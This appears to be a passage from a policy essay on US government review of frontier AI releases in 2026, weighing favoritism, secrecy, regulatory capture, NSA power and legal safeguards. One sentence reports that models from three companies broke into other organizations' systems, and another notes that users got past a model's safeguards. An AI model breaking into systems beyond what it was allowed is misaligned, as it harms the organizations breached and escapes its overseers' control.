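"De facto licensing" accurately describes what happened to GPT-5.6, since OpenAI wanted to sell the model but waited until officials agreed. A court could not easily have intervened, because OpenAI had consented. The term is less clearly accurate for the months that followed, because most of the evidence that developers wait for approval comes from this one model, and the accord includes no approval step.

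The government's priorities are also hard to reconcile with what supporters of licensing want it to achieve. In June, officials forced a model offline to guard against misuse by foreigners, because users could get past its safeguards. When models from three companies broke into other organizations' systems, which is much closer to a loss of control, the government's main response was a pledge of self-policing.

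### Favoritism and retaliation

Critics' main fear is that officials will use licensing to reward friends and punish enemies. The Center for American Progress imagines the administration naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election, but not the Democratic National Committee. It also imagines a president holding back one company's model while clearing one from a competitor in which his family has invested. Reddy mentions proposals for the government to take equity stakes in AI developers, which would let officials delay the competitors of a company the government partly owns. The James Madison Institute argues that a choke point designed with good intentions becomes a political tool for the next administration.

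None of these abuses has come to light, and the known facts are ambiguous. The administration gave Anthropic, which was fighting the Pentagon in court, an order backed by criminal penalties, but only made a request of OpenAI, which had signed a contract with the Pentagon for classified work. That looks like favoritism, but a request may have been enough for OpenAI because GPT-5.6 had not launched, whereas Anthropic's Fable 5 was already on sale with a reported flaw. Because the reasons are secret, outsiders can't tell which explanation is right, and the administration can't clear itself even if it acted honestly.

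Supporters of licensing can answer that officials did all this without a licensing law. A president who wants to hurt a developer can already use government contracts, export law and public pressure, and a statute with clear criteria would at least let the company hold officials to those criteria. I find this reply about half convincing. The existing tools are crude and attract attention, while a license requirement gives officials a say over every release, and they can punish a company just by delaying. The reply works only if a developer may release its model when officials miss their deadline.

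### Secrecy

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy nonprofit, objects that the framework exists to protect the public and that "if only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work."

Officials have good reason to keep their hacking test secret. If they published it, developers could train models to score just below the threshold, and foreign governments would learn what the NSA can detect. But the executive order classifies only the test, so officials could still publish who decides, how long the decision may take and what happens to a model above the threshold.

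Even with secrecy, some security risks remain. The Congressional Research Service warns that collecting sensitive model details and threat data in federal systems could make those systems targets.

### Capture by the largest companies

Regulatory capture is when an industry comes to control the officials meant to regulate it. Smaller and open-source developers were mostly left out of the August briefings. They worry that customers will prefer "government-approved" closed models, although the framework also appears to exclude open-weight models from review. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls the result a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" and expects it to be more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's policy.

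The cost of compliance partly justifies this worry. Suppose secure facilities and staff to deal with reviewers cost a developer $10 million a year. That is 0.05% of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion and 20% for one that earns $50 million. Lawmakers can exempt smaller companies, as most of the bills do, but the exemption may not last if a small company builds a dangerous model.

Axios reported in December that Sacks had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports that in September he had asked why AI companies need the government's permission to slow down. A single company can slow down without permission, but it would lose customers to competitors that kept going. If the companies agreed among themselves to hold back their products, they might violate antitrust law. The companies' interest in regulation therefore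 doesn't show that their argument is wrong.

Self-regulation is also open to capture, since six large companies signed the accord and will meet regularly to write the standards for their own industry. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, nevertheless considers the accord "in many ways a positive step". One can defend preferring it to licensing, because newcomers can ignore a voluntary standard that big companies have captured, but big companies that capture a licensing authority can keep newcomers out of the market. The drawback is that a captured voluntary standard will probably be weak, so the choice depends on whether one worries more about careless developers or about established companies shielded from competition.

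### Power in the executive branch

Under the June order, the NSA's director decides which models are covered. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, argues that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned".

The administration has a practical reason to choose the NSA, since few civilian officials know as much about hacking. But the NSA also breaks into foreign computers, so a model that is good at hacking is useful to it. An agency with 30 days of early access could be tempted to keep the model from others for longer than safety requires. The executive order calls for restrictions on how the government uses the models it receives, but leaves the details to the unpublished framework.

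The James Madison Institute prefers an idea from the policy writers Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier. Developers would show models with new capabilities to CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, a few weeks before release. Officials could prepare for the threats but could not block a release. This would remove most of the opportunity for abuse, but it would also leave no protection against a developer that ignores a warning.

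### Speech

The Center for American Progress fears that officials could secretly demand changes to what a model tells users before letting a company release it. Trump has already issued an executive order against "woke AI" in the federal government.

The Supreme Court ruled on similar informal pressure in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). A Rhode Island commission had told a book distributor which titles it considered objectionable and reminded the distributor that the commission could recommend prosecution. The distributor stopped selling the titles. The Court held that this was unconstitutional censorship, even though the commission had no power to ban books. A request to change a model's political answers, sent to a developer that remembers what happened to Anthropic, would look much the same.

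A condition about hacking is easier to defend because it concerns what the model can do to computers rather than the opinions it expresses. Even for speech, formal licensing can be constitutional. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court accepted that a state could review films in advance if the censor bore the burden of proof, acted within a short fixed time, and had to obtain a prompt court ruling to ban a film. A licensing law with similar protections might therefore be easier to defend under the Constitution than a voluntary system without them.

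### Safeguards and what they cost

Published standards would have helped most with the question Anthropic faced in June of how serious a bypass has to be before the government may take a model offline. Officials would also have had to apply the same standard to GPT-5.5. But written standards go out of date within months in this field, and a developer might do no more than they require.

With a deadline, OpenAI would have known on June 26 when its wait would end. But deadlines make reviews less thorough, because officials who run out of time have to allow the release of a model they still have doubts about. A deadline also needs to cover the whole wait. The executive order's 30-day limit covers only the government's access, so officials could meet it and still ask a developer to limit its model to trusted partners indefinitely.

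If the law had required written reasons, Lutnick would have had to say in June whether he was acting on Amazon's findings or on the reports about foreign access to Mythos, and why the order covered both models. Writing those reasons might take a day, and officials could put any secrets in a classified annex. But an adversary can sometimes work out what the government knows from even a careful public summary.

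A court could review those reasons, but Congress would first have to narrow the exemption that shields most export control decisions from judicial review. A judge can read classified evidence in private, so review need not expose it. Review also need not delay the response to an emergency if the order stays in force while the court decides. Apart from judges' usual deference on national security, the main limit is speed. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company that asked for a hearing on the day of the June order might have had to wait 30 days for the Commerce Secretary's decision before going to court. Secretary Lutnick lifted the whole order after 18 days. For short restrictions, review is mainly useful because officials are more careful about what they sign when they expect to defend it in court.

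An independent agency would have kept decisions about Anthropic's models separate from a cabinet whose defense secretary was in court against the company. Its members would serve fixed terms, and the president could dismiss them only for misconduct. But the Supreme Court has limited such protections, for example in a 2020 case about an agency with a single head, so a determined president might still be able to remove members for other reasons. A new agency would also need many months to hire experts and get them security clearances, and would depend on the NSA for evidence until then.

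Emergency orders could expire automatically. If the June order had lasted only two weeks, Lutnick would have had to justify renewing it on June 26, the day he relaxed it for a list of approved organizations. An expiry date could also have ended his standing threat to restore the license requirement. But an order could lapse while the model is still dangerous, so officials need a way to renew it on new evidence.

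A congressional override is the slowest of these protections. The June order ended before Congress could have passed anything. Since *INS v. Chadha* (1983), Congress can't cancel an executive decision without passing a bill that the president may veto, so an override would usually need two-thirds of both chambers. Lawmakers could instead make a restriction expire after, say, 90 days unless a new law extends it, so that the president would need Congress's agreement to continue it. This suits a long ban on a powerful model, but a divided Congress could let a justified ban lapse.

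Most of these safeguards apply to formal decisions, but the GPT-5.6 delay followed an informal request, so OpenAI had no order to appeal and nothing that could expire. Officials who face strict rules for orders may make more requests instead. The Center for American Progress wants its protections to apply "regardless of the authority used", and for requests the most practical of them is disclosure. Congress could require officials to put any request to delay or limit a model in writing, send it to the relevant committees within a few days, and publish it once the model is released. In June, this would have given up little secrecy, because OpenAI had already disclosed the request publicly, and the public would also have learned which official made it and why.
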